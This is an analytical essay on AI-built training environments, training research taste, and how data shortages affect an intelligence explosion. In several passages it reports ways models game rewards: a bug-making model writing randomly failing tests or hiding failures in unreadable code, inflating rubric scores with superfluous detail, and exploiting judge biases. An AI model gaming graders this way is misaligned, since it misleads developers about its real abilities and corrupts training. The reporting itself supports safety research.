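The other reason applies to AI research in particular. Davidson points out in his Forethought essay that an AI company can observe this work directly. If the AI systems doing its research keep misreading the results of experiments, the company can study their mistakes, have AI spend a long time writing good demonstrations and tests, and build environments to train that skill. Its human experts can help until AI makes them obsolete, which Davidson expects fairly deep into the software intelligence explosion.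 Barber and Denain report that companies already build some environments themselves, partly because they have in-house expertise in fields like AI research.

A company that wants to train AI to run a hospital ward has to get access to a ward first. Sceptics told the publication Transformer that AI can't create realistic data about such places until it understands them, and can't understand them until it has the data. The objection is weaker for AI research, because AI systems that help with it produce records of the work every day.

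A check may measure only part of what the developer wants, which weakens the argument from easy checking. METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it was, because it was badly formatted, was poorly written or came with too few tests. More environments graded by tests would give a model more practice at passing tests, but not necessarily at the rest of the job.

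Artificial tasks may also differ from the problems people actually have. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), creating tasks by inserting bugs takes few resources because one working environment can support many bugs. But these bugs come from changes an AI made rather than from problems a user noticed, so recent projects mix artificial tasks with real ones.

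A training environment may be hard to check even when a model's answers are easy to check. Its builder has to know whether the task is fair, whether the grader can be tricked, and whether the skill will carry over to other work.

### Experiments with AI-built environments

In several experiments, researchers have trained models on tasks that AI largely produced. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had one model both create and repair bugs. In *SWE-growth* (2026), Liang, Huang and colleagues added a stronger model as a teacher. *BugPilot* (2025), from Microsoft and several universities, describes AI agents that tried to add features to existing programs and sometimes accidentally broke them.

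The table compares these experiments with *SWE-Universe*. SWE-bench Pro is a harder test than SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public problems.

| Experiment | AI-built training material | What people supplied | Improvement | Comparison with human-made data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | New bugs throughout 150 training steps | Existing projects, ready to run | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro | Better throughout training |
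| Chen and colleagues | 807,693 environments | Projects, fixes, most task descriptions and many tests | From 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified | None |
| Liang and colleagues | Bugs based on 101 real issues | The 101 issues, with fixes and tests | From 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro | No direct one |
| *BugPilot* | About 1,200 training examples | Existing projects | Final model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified | 2% better than other bug datasets, with half the data |

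Wei and colleagues ran the clearest comparison with human-made data. They gave their model a software project without instructions for testing it. In its first role, the model worked out how to run the tests, removed or changed some code to create a bug, and weakened the tests so they no longer caught it. In its second role, it saw what the original tests had required and had to make the program meet those requirements again. Automatic checks rejected a bug if, for example, too few tests failed or one of the changed files had nothing to do with the failure.

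The model tried eight times to fix each bug. In its bug-making role, it earned the most for bugs that were difficult but possible to fix. It earned 0.775 points for a bug that one attempt fixed, lost 0.575 for a bug that seven attempts fixed, and lost 0.8 for a bug that all or none fixed. In its repair role, it earned one point for a complete fix and lost one otherwise.

Wei and colleagues also trained a second model on the same projects with the same settings, but gave it issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-taught model stayed ahead of it on both benchmarks. They show the lead in a chart but don't state its size in the text, and they estimate the noise on SWE-bench Verified at about two points.

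Some of the self-taught model's advantage may have come from getting new tasks as it improved, so we also can't conclude that each AI-made task was better than a human-made one. In another test, a model that trained only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs did worse, even though AI had made those bugs too.

The results also depended on human work that the method doesn't count as training data. When Wei and colleagues just asked the model to insert bugs, it made trivial one-line changes that taught it little. The best version sometimes undid real changes from a project's history, so it drew on problems that programmers had faced. Rewarding the model for choosing the right difficulty gave almost the same results as rewarding it for any valid bug. The model could produce useful tasks, but there's little sign that it had learned to design its own curriculum.

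Wei and colleagues also explain why this method could get worse as models become more capable. A bug-maker could write a test that fails at random 80% of the time, earning close to the highest possible reward while the model repairing the bug learns nothing. Banning changes to the tests wouldn't solve the problem, because the bug-maker could hide the random failure in the program itself and make the code unreadable. It could also stick to one narrow kind of problem, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers. These are theoretical possibilities, not experimental results, but because of them Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the tasks close to real code and limiting how far the bug-maker can drift from its instructions.

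*SWE-Universe* shows how far AI can increase the quantity of environments, but it is weaker evidence about their quality. Chen and colleagues achieved the improvement in the table by training a smaller model on 500,000 of a larger model's successful attempts at the tasks, so the smaller model may have gained partly by copying the larger one. In a separate RL run, another model learned from its own attempts and improved from about 32% to 42% on a test covering several programming languages. That supports the claim that the AI-written graders give useful scores. But without a comparison against the same number of human-built environments, we don't know how much automation lowered the quality.

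Liang and colleagues found that AI can generate valid tasks that are useless for the current model. They had a model attempt each of 63 tasks four times. It failed every attempt on 47 and passed every attempt on three, leaving 13 tasks, or 21%, where the RL method could compare a success with a failure. Their teacher model succeeded at least twice on nine of the 47 hard tasks, and its solutions could serve as demonstrations. Counting those nine, about 35% of the tasks were useful.

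The teacher also improved the final results. Without it, two rounds of self-play raised the score on SWE-bench Pro by only 1.4 points, to 29.1%. Wei and colleagues reported a much larger gain of 7.8 points, but they started from a model that hadn't yet gone through RL and used 512 GPUs for a standard run. With the teacher and a better way of choosing tasks, self-play starting from 101 issues gained four points. That put it about level with a model trained by a different method on thousands of problems, which reached 31.1%.

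This method relied on a teacher model that was already better than the student, scoring 38.5% on the same test. That is a problem for takeoff forecasts, because a company training the world's best model has no better model to copy. It could have its model think for longer to produce the demonstrations, or ask human experts for them, but Liang and colleagues' results don't show how well either would work.

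All four experiments also started from software that people had written. AI multiplied the number of exercises and sometimes made them harder, which helps with shortages of quantity and, to some extent, quality. The experiments provide less evidence about coverage, because plenty of data already exists for software repair. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes some attempts to go further, including one that turns medical datasets into coding problems, though people had to collect those datasets first.

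### What environment builders say

People who build environments for a living mostly say AI helps but can't yet do the job alone. Their tasks are often harder and less standard than those in the experiments.

Founders and researchers told Barber and Denain that the biggest difficulty is making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher added that it's hard to find people who can oversee the process, and to stop contractors from having a language model do the work. A company that pays for human expertise may therefore get AI-generated data without knowing it.

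Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize, argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that specialists' unwritten knowledge has become the bottleneck to AI progress. Their example is an infrastructure engineer, who has to keep a large computer system running when parts of it fail, protect it from attacks, and prepare it for more users. Simple tests don't capture most of this. The three writers think specialists will have to work full time, sometimes for months, on training environments for this kind of work, because occasional contractors won't understand it well enough.

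Mechanize's description of its own work fits this view. The company has around 35 staff, and one engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish. Each task has to show that current models lack some important ability, and colleagues review every submission. But the company's job advertisement says that engineers will use coding agents "heavily" and need to notice when the agents fail in subtle ways.

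Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, also told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing the attacks takes experts in breaking AI systems, and few top ones are available to hire. McIntyre thinks this could eventually change, but warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

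His account seems to contradict that of the founder who had little trouble finding experts, but the two may need different people. There are millions of competent programmers but far fewer people who are outstanding at attacking AI models. AI research may be closer to the second case, at least if the goal is to teach a model the judgement of the best researchers.

A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* claims that only humans can measure the limits of AI's abilities in most fields. Mathematics is an exception because the answer is clearly right or wrong. The speaker says a model has great trouble finding its own mistakes in a slide presentation, so a person should write the grading criteria. The claim about humans is probably too strong as a general rule, since models can already write grading criteria good enough to train on in some fields.

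Mechanize says that AI labs use its environments for training, and Trajectory Labs sells to several leading AI companies, so both would benefit if their customers believed that good environments require rare experts. But both would also save money by replacing those experts with AI, so Mechanize's continued hiring for this work is better evidence that experts are needed than its essays are. The essay by Besiroglu and colleagues dates from July 2025, before much of the recent improvement in coding agents.

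Even partial automation could greatly increase the number of tasks an expert can make. Suppose an expert spends six hours building the software and grader for a task, and four hours choosing the skill and checking the result. If AI did all the building, the expert could make 2.5 times as many tasks. To make ten times as many, AI would have to cut the expert's total time per task from ten hours to one. *AI 2027* requires something closer to the tenfold increase, since its fictional company quickly builds environments for whatever skills its AI still lacks.

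### Is this already part of the trend?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that better RL environments had probably already produced a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. He was responding to some people's argument that AI companies had been using poor environments and that progress would jump once they got good ones. Greenblatt expected further improvements, but only enough to keep progress on its existing path.

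He argues more broadly that a steady trend can come from many separate advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress for better environments would be counting that progress twice.

Greenblatt also considered whether progress might jump once AI could build good environments by itself. He thought the effect would grow gradually, because AI would first help people build mediocre ones. He guessed human engineers need a few days to create a new class of high-quality environment, so AI might have to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability before it could do this mostly alone. He expected AI to reach that point in about three years, around 2028. *AI 2027* places this milestone in March 2027.

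The date depends heavily on the speed of progress. For example, a model that can do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability needs four doublings to reach 24 hours. That would take 28 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 14 months if each takes three and a half.

Progress in coding has since been faster than Greenblatt expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he writes that METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Its author had guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided this was too low after Claude Opus 4.6 reached around 12 hours early in the year. METR's estimates for such long tasks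 are quite uncertain.

So Greenblatt's general expectation of steady progress was too cautious, at least for coding, but that doesn't refute his narrower claim about environments. In the 2026 post, he attributes his change of mind mainly to stronger models than he had expected, impressive results on very large tasks, a coming increase in training compute, and better ways of organising AI agents. He also mentions that companies can more easily train AI on tasks that can be checked reliably and with little effort, so better environments may have contributed. But companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to separate the effect of better environments from that of other factors.

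Greenblatt's update also suggests that the 24-hour estimate may be the wrong way to think about the problem. He now believes that AI can handle far longer tasks if they need few new ideas and their results are easy and inexpensive to check. In March 2026, he estimated that the length at which AI completes half of such tasks was between a month and several years of human work. If building an environment were one of these tasks, AI could already do much of it. But Redwood Research lists it among the tasks that might or might not qualify, because it isn't very easy to judge whether an environment is reasonable, and it's unclear how much harm a large number of flawed ones would do.

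How far AI can build its own training environments probably depends on what kind they are. A builder can test a script that turns a pull request into a training task by checking whether it distinguishes the old code from the new, and AI already builds these scripts by the hundreds of thousands. A new class of environment, for a skill nobody has trained before, has no such test, so its builder may learn whether it works only after training a model on it. A company could therefore automate the first kind well before the second, but AI would need to build the second kind to fill gaps in coverage.

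## Whether research taste can be trained without human judgment

Research taste is probably the most important skill that still needs a new class of training environment. The fastest takeoffs in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* usually depend on research taste, and little data demonstrates the skill. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as a reason a company might stay dependent on human labour. If people still have to choose the experiments, each extra AI researcher adds less.

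Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that research could speed up greatly even if AI never acquires good taste, because most progress comes from small improvements and each human researcher could direct many more of them. But it also says people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end. A reward that teaches one of these kinds of judgement may be useless for the others.

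The table lists six signals that a company could use to train taste through RL.

| Signal | What earns the reward | Delay | Compute | Human judgement involved | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a chosen experiment | Improvement on a benchmark | Hours to months | High | Choice of benchmark and starting point | Fitting the benchmark, choosing safe gains |
| Prediction of a result | Agreement with the record | Seconds | Low, once the record exists | Choice of which experiments to run and what to measure | Memorising results |
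| Citations or acceptance | Anticipating or earning them | Months to years | Low | Opinions of readers and reviewers | Fashionable topics, attractive abstracts |
| Rubric from a paper | Share of criteria a plan meets | Seconds to minutes | Low | Choices of the paper's authors | Longer and more complicated plans |
| Another model's rating | The judge's preference | Seconds | Low | Text and ratings that trained the judge | Exploiting the judge's biases |
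| Expert's rating | The expert's preference | Minutes to days | Almost none | All of it | Persuasive writing that hides weaknesses |

### Running the experiment

The most direct way to reward research taste is to use the experiment's result. The model chooses an experiment, the company runs it, and the model gets a higher reward if the change it tests works. No one has to rate the model's choice, but a person does have to decide beforehand what to measure.

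Testing research ideas is expensive. A computer can check most programs quickly, but *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) estimates that measuring a research idea can take anywhere from hours to decades of GPU time. This is hard to avoid because, as *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) explains, many copies of a model can share chips while they write code, but each experiment occupies its own machine for as long as it runs. As the research tasks get longer, experiments come to account for most of the cost of training.

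Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide figures for a rough estimate in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 AI experiments that took 171,862 GPU-hours in total on Nvidia's H100 chips. The pretraining experiments that used the least compute trained a 100-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards, and took about 18 GPU-hours each. Experiments that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to code through RL took about 407 GPU-hours each.

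The next table shows what 10,000 rewards would cost if each needed its own experiment. The last two rows are extrapolations that assume developers increase the training text in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much compute.

| Experiment behind each reward | GPU-hours each | GPU-hours for 10,000 | Time on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 100 million parameters | 17.9 | 179,000 | Under 2 hours |
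| RL for coding, 7 billion parameters | 407 | 4.07 million | 41 hours |
| Pretraining, 1 billion parameters | 1,790 | 17.9 million | About a week |
| Pretraining, 10 billion parameters | 179,000 | 1.79 billion | About 2 years |

A large AI company could easily afford the first row. But the rewards would cover only 1,250 problems if the training method compared eight choices for each one. The bigger worry is that a model trained this way would learn what works for tiny models, and some of that may not work for large ones.

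Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. It measured success by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But the work still depended on human judgment, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

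Models can also game measured results. A model that sees the scores guiding its search may pick changes that improve its results on those test questions but help nowhere else. Foster and colleagues used a hidden evaluation because this problem had undermined long searches by the research agent they were building on. Rewarding immediate improvement also discourages experiments that fail but teach researchers something useful.

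### Predicting results already on record

A company can save most of the compute that new experiments would need by hiding the results of old ones and rewarding the model for predicting them. If each prediction took one GPU a minute, 10,000 predictions would use 167 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of what 10,000 of the smallest experiments would use. Even at ten minutes each, the predictions would use less than 1%.

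The 480 experiments that Wang and colleagues ran on the smallest model would yield almost 115,000 pairs to compare. But a model trained on these pairs would still be learning from only 480 results, and with enough repetition it could memorise them.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models read about two competing ideas and had to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding related papers. But a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned for the task, with the same tool, was right about 77% of the time and did better than human experts.

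In 2026, Wang and colleagues got useful predictions from Claude Opus 5 on a somewhat different task, without training it for that task. They described a training setup and asked the model to predict the effects of changes ranging from small adjustments to new architectures. They then compared the model's ranking of the changes with the measured ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across five setups, the model averaged 0.51 without past results and 0.77 when its prompt included records of earlier experiments in the same setup.

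Records from other setups also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five pretraining setups. Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model picked three experiments out of 16, having records from the same setup cut by 58% the improvement it lost by missing the best one. In a longer test with 24 picks over eight rounds, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setup and 11.6% larger with records from other setups.

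Access to records of past experiments mattered more than which model made the prediction. On the smallest pretraining setup, the weakest of 13 models scored 0.64 with records, while the strongest scored 0.62 without them. Letting Claude Opus 5 think for longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, but adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. A company that already has a large archive of experiments could therefore improve its AI's choices at little extra cost. Building the archive is expensive, however, and a company that adopts new methods has to keep paying to extend it.

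Records of past experiments can also mislead. In one case, most records from other setups suggested that a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, would help. The new setup already used Muon, and the variant made results worse. A simple statistical method based on similar past experiments predicted an improvement, while Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted worse results without seeing any records.

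Foster and colleagues tested this kind of prediction inside a working research agent. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions, and a language model read the code and earlier results, then picked one to run. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. Adding this selector raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 equals the best published result. When the selector could run small pilot experiments first, the score reached 0.729. In both cases, the agent took about 15 hours to match the score it had reached in 24 hours without the selector.

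To find out how much a perfect selector would gain, the researchers also ran every candidate and kept the highest-scoring one, ignoring the extra computing time. That gave 0.748, so the pilot experiments captured about 70% of the possible improvement. The modest gain even from perfect selection suggests that picking the best immediate option is only part of taste, which also includes coming up with good options and recognising weak starts that could lead somewhere.

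These two experiments used existing models without training them to predict. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained on public leaderboards to judge which of two ideas would do better. These models matched or beat frontier models, but the leaderboards may contain errors, and the project hasn't yet shown that its models help researchers choose what to work on.

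*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* provides the strongest evidence that predictions can serve as rewards. Research agents were trained using a model's predictions in place of real experiments. Training was three to four times faster and produced better agents than the standard method, even though the predicted rewards were biased and noisy. With much longer training, an agent might learn to propose ideas that the predictor overrates. The company could catch this by running some of the experiments for real.

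### Citations as a measure of importance

An experiment can show that an idea works without showing that it was worth pursuing. Citations come closer to measuring importance. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and period, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations.

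A model got credit only if it chose the correct paper in both orderings of the pair, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. It also scored 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers rated higher.

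Tong and colleagues tested whether the models were relying only on author prestige or subject popularity. They compared papers linked to the same faculty member and, separately, papers on closely matched topics. The benefit of training was still 8 to 12 percentage points in these tests.

They then used a smaller citation-trained model as a judge to reward another model for proposing follow-ups to recent papers. Three other language models compared the new ideas with those of the same model before training, and picked the new ones 81.5% of the time. With a judge that had no citation training, the new ideas still won 73% of the time. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to propose ideas that language models pick, with citation training adding 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the ideas, so we don't know whether they were good research.

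Training on citations also relies on human judgement. Citations cheaply collect the opinions of thousands of researchers, including their fashions and blind spots. A model could earn a citation-based reward by writing an appealing abstract on a popular topic.

The delay in getting citations would become a serious problem during a takeoff. If AI research went ten times faster than today, a company would make 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace while it waited two years for citations. Research that the company kept secret would get no citations at all.

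### Rubrics, model judges and experts

Rubrics can provide a reward within minutes. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read published papers and extract a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each. The model being trained wrote plans of up to 750 words, and a frozen copy of it graded them. Only the grader could see the criteria, which made grading easier than planning.

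To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time overall, but only 36% of the time on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary complexity. They also judged 84% of the criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan. Their judgments are better evidence than a favorable evaluation by another model, though the experts didn't carry out the plans either.

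The extra complexity was partly a sign of gaming. After about 120 training steps, the copy kept giving higher grades, but a stronger model's grades no longer rose to match. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They acknowledge that a company training the best model available would have no stronger model to check it against, and would need human experts instead.

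The criteria come from human choices. One research goal was to improve the documentation that AI models read before using software tools. Its rubric required a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, presumably because the original paper had used one. A better plan that used a different method would lose points. Goel and colleagues also leave human researchers to decide which goals are new and valuable enough to pursue.

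A company could skip extracting rubrics and ask a model which plan it prefers. That model would still have learned its preferences mostly from human writing, and language models tend to favour longer answers. Three leading models, voting together, agreed with the experts only modestly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such ratings can show that one model plans better than another on average, but they are unreliable for any particular plan.

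A large set of expert ratings can be affordable. At the 45 minutes per comparison that Goel and colleagues allowed, 10,000 ratings would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four people working full time for a year. Disagreement among experts is a harder problem than cost. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) finds that one researcher's taste can differ substantially from that of the wider group. A model can learn from ratings to imitate a particular expert, but the ratings don't show which expert is right.

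### Anthropic's comparison with its own researchers

Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which staff used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next.

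Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher makes a poor decision one time in five, and Mythos Preview does as well as those models the other four times, Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time overall.

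The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same decisions. However, the judge had the results of the researcher's choice but had to estimate how the model's suggestion would have turned out. It may also share some biases with the models it rated, although the 20% result shows that it didn't simply favour Claude.

A company could use the same procedure as a reward. AI companies produce many of these sessions in their ordinary work, and judging a decision is easier once you know the outcome. Training on them might teach a model to notice when an investigation is unproductive, which a benchmark score measures only indirectly. Anthropic presents the procedure only as a way to measure progress.

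### Which decisions can do without human ratings

A company already has a training signal for choosing between experiments with a fixed goal, and it needs very little human judgement. People choose the measure once, and the company can then use recorded results to reward any number of choices. AI systems add to this record as they run more experiments. Such choices make up much of a researcher's daily work, but the evidence so far comes mainly from small models and short searches.

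The same should be possible for deciding which results to trust. A company can repeat an experiment, or try it on a larger model, and reward its AI for predicting whether the result holds up. That would use compute instead of experts' time. None of the experiments described here trained a model specifically to do this.

Recognising a dead end is harder to score, because there is no record of what an abandoned approach might have achieved. A judge with hindsight can help if the researcher later found a better approach. Otherwise, the company would have to continue some abandoned projects to find out whether stopping was right.

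No training signal yet exists for choosing which problems matter that doesn't depend on human judgment. Citations, rubrics and expert ratings all reflect human opinions about importance. In AI research, a company could check whether a line of work improved its next model, but a new model depends on thousands of decisions, so its success is weak evidence about any one of them.

How much this would slow an intelligence explosion depends on how often AI researchers need new goals from people. If people could spend a week setting goals that kept AI researchers usefully busy for a year, human judgement would hardly limit the pace. But if people had to decide what to aim for next after every important result, the AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting.

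## Whether a data shortage stops acceleration or only delays it

If AI companies keep depending on people for some of their training data, an intelligence explosion might take longer while still speeding up, or it might stop speeding up. In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that data shortages would only make it take longer. His argument has five premises:

1. So far, developers have improved the quality of training data mostly by drawing on human experts and the things they have built.
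2. To go beyond the best of that material, AI has to make better data itself, which is harder.
3. When AI invents a new technique, there is no human literature to teach other models how to use it.
4. Both problems make each step of progress harder by about the same factor.
5. Without these problems, each step would take less time than the one before.

If all five are true, each step still takes less time than the one before, but the whole explosion takes longer. Davidson would be surprised if it took more than twice as long.

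Even doubling the length of an explosion would matter. If three years of AI progress took two years instead of one, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as before the explosion, rather than three times.

### The human-quality ceiling

According to Davidson, past improvements have only moved training data closer to the human-quality ceiling, which is the best data developers can get from human experts and their work. Filtering removes data far below the ceiling, and augmentation adds data close to it. Data suppliers such as Scale AI have also moved from crowds of ordinary workers to credentialed experts.

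Once an AI surpasses the best human experts, its company has no one better to record. The AI would instead have to train on answers it reached by thinking for a long time, which would be better than its quick ones. Suppose a model designs a good experiment 30% of the time when it answers at once and 60% of the time after hours of thought. Training on the slow answers could raise the success rate of its quick answers toward 60%, and the improved model could then repeat the process. But long thinking uses compute, which is scarce during an intelligence explosion.

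Davidson doesn't expect progress to stop at the ceiling, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build RL environments for tasks they couldn't do themselves, and a model that succeeds at those tasks produces examples no person could have produced. He thinks data quality will keep improving, but at a higher cost.

### The paradigm tax

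Davidson uses the term "paradigm tax" for the data shortage AI would create by inventing things its training data doesn't cover. He expects AI to match human researchers by running many fast copies that still need far more examples than people do. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, including millions of posts about current AI methods and billions of lines of code.

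This material becomes less useful if AI invents something as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adding a paper about the invention to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough, because models learned about the Transformer from many tutorials, forum answers and programs that used it in different ways. AI would have to write a similarly varied collection about its own technique. Until it did, it could fall back below the level of human researchers.

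In his rough figures for the start of the explosion, Davidson assumes that AI and people together supply ten times as much cognitive labour as before, and that labour accounts for half of research progress. Software progress would then be about three times as fast. If unfamiliar techniques halved the value of that labour, it would be about 2.2 times as fast. A company could avoid this loss by sticking to familiar techniques, but it would then miss out on better ones.

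Davidson gives two accounts of how long the tax lasts. In his summary, he says every new paradigm arrives without a literature, so every step takes longer. Later in the essay, he writes that the problem disappears once AI has learned to master unfamiliar ideas, so the tax slows the explosion only once. The two accounts are compatible if the tax recurs with each new paradigm until AI can learn well from few examples, which he expects to happen late in the explosion. In a footnote in Forethought's newsletter, he adds that AI may eventually learn new paradigms much better than people, since it can read everything about them and thousands of copies can practise at once.

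### The constant handicap

Davidson illustrates the argument with an intelligence explosion that takes 4 months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a data shortage made both steps take 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

Suppose four equal steps of progress would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months without a data shortage.

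| Effect of the data shortage | Length of each step (months) | Total (months) | Does progress still accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 | Yes |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | 33.75 | Yes, each step is still half the last |
| Only the first two steps take 50% longer | 18, 9, 3, 1.5 | 31.5 | Yes |
| The last two steps take three times as long | 12, 6, 9, 4.5 | 31.5 | Yes, after one slowdown |
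| Every step takes three extra months | 15, 9, 6, 4.5 | 34.5 | Yes, but no step can take less than three months |
| The handicap grows by half at each step | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 | 32.8 | Yes, but less strongly |
| The handicap doubles at each step | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 | No |

In general, the next step is shorter than the current one if

handicap at the next step ÷ handicap at this step < original length of this step ÷ original length of the next

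In the example, the right-hand side is 2, so acceleration continues as long as the handicap grows by less than a factor of 2 per step. If the steps would otherwise have shrunk only from 12 months to 11, a handicap increase of about 9% would cancel the acceleration.

The total length is a poor guide to whether progress will keep accelerating. Three of the rows have totals between 32 and 35 months, with every step shorter than the last. But the fifth step would take just over a month with a constant 50% handicap, and nearly four months if the handicap grew by half each time or added three months to every step. So even if Davidson is right that the explosion would take less than twice as long, the acceleration might be much weaker than he expects.

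The row with three extra months matters because some data work may take a fixed amount of time. For example, a company that wants to train AI to choose research directions may have to wait for long projects to finish. Ord considers it very unlikely that each round of the feedback loop can keep getting shorter indefinitely. If rounds reach a minimum length and each brings the same percentage gain, progress settles at a fast but steady rate. He also lists training data among the possible ceilings on AI's abilities, since a shortage could leave a very intelligent system unable to learn certain skills.

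### Would the handicap stay constant?

Davidson defends the constant handicap by comparing two successive improvements above the human-quality ceiling. Both are harder than they would be with better human data, but the lack of it affects the second no more than the first. This is true of the human data that has run out, but it leaves open whether the AI-made data that replaces it will get harder to produce.

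If a data shortage means that every step needs 50% more research, the return to research effort (r) stays the same. But if data stops improving, r falls by the share of past gains that data contributed.

Davidson uses similar arithmetic for compute. He writes that if algorithms would improve only half as fast without ever-larger training runs, r would be half as high, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. He classes this as a compute bottleneck, but the same arithmetic applies to any source of past gains that runs out, including expert data. His argument therefore works only if AI-made data keeps improving and each improvement takes a roughly constant multiple of the resources it would have taken with human help.

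That multiple might grow for several reasons. One is that good examples might get rarer. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The sample efficiency black hole* that RL can only reinforce successes that sometimes occur, which is why developers need so many expert demonstrations to begin with. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about ten times as many attempts to produce a good example as one that succeeds once in 100. Above the ceiling, no expert can demonstrate the first success. But a better model also succeeds more often, so good examples become rarer only if the tasks worth learning get harder faster than the model improves.

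Each example might also need more compute. Suppose a company uses 20% of its compute to generate data, and the compute needed for that data doubles at each step. After three steps, the data would need 160% of the company's compute. If software efficiency also doubled at each step, the share would stay at 20%. So the rising need for compute is a growing handicap only if it outpaces the gains in efficiency.

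Checking might get harder too, though perhaps less so in AI research than elsewhere. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson, acknowledge that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman AI, but argue that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems to see which ones speed up their own progress. This works best for changes with quick results, and each check could take longer if later steps depend more on choosing research directions.

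Finally, the gap in the literature might widen as AI invents more techniques. The first may be a variation on the Transformer, so much of what people have written would still help, but the fifth might build on four others that no person has written about. Davidson notes that purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture with some human data, and the human part would become more outdated with each invention. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own output, without special precautions, stop improving or even get worse.

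A company would presumably take precautions, such as discarding answers that fail a check and adding the results of new experiments. *From AGI to ASI* also suggests that millions of users could help produce data slightly beyond a model's current abilities. AI researchers would also leave records of their work, so the literature on new techniques would grow.

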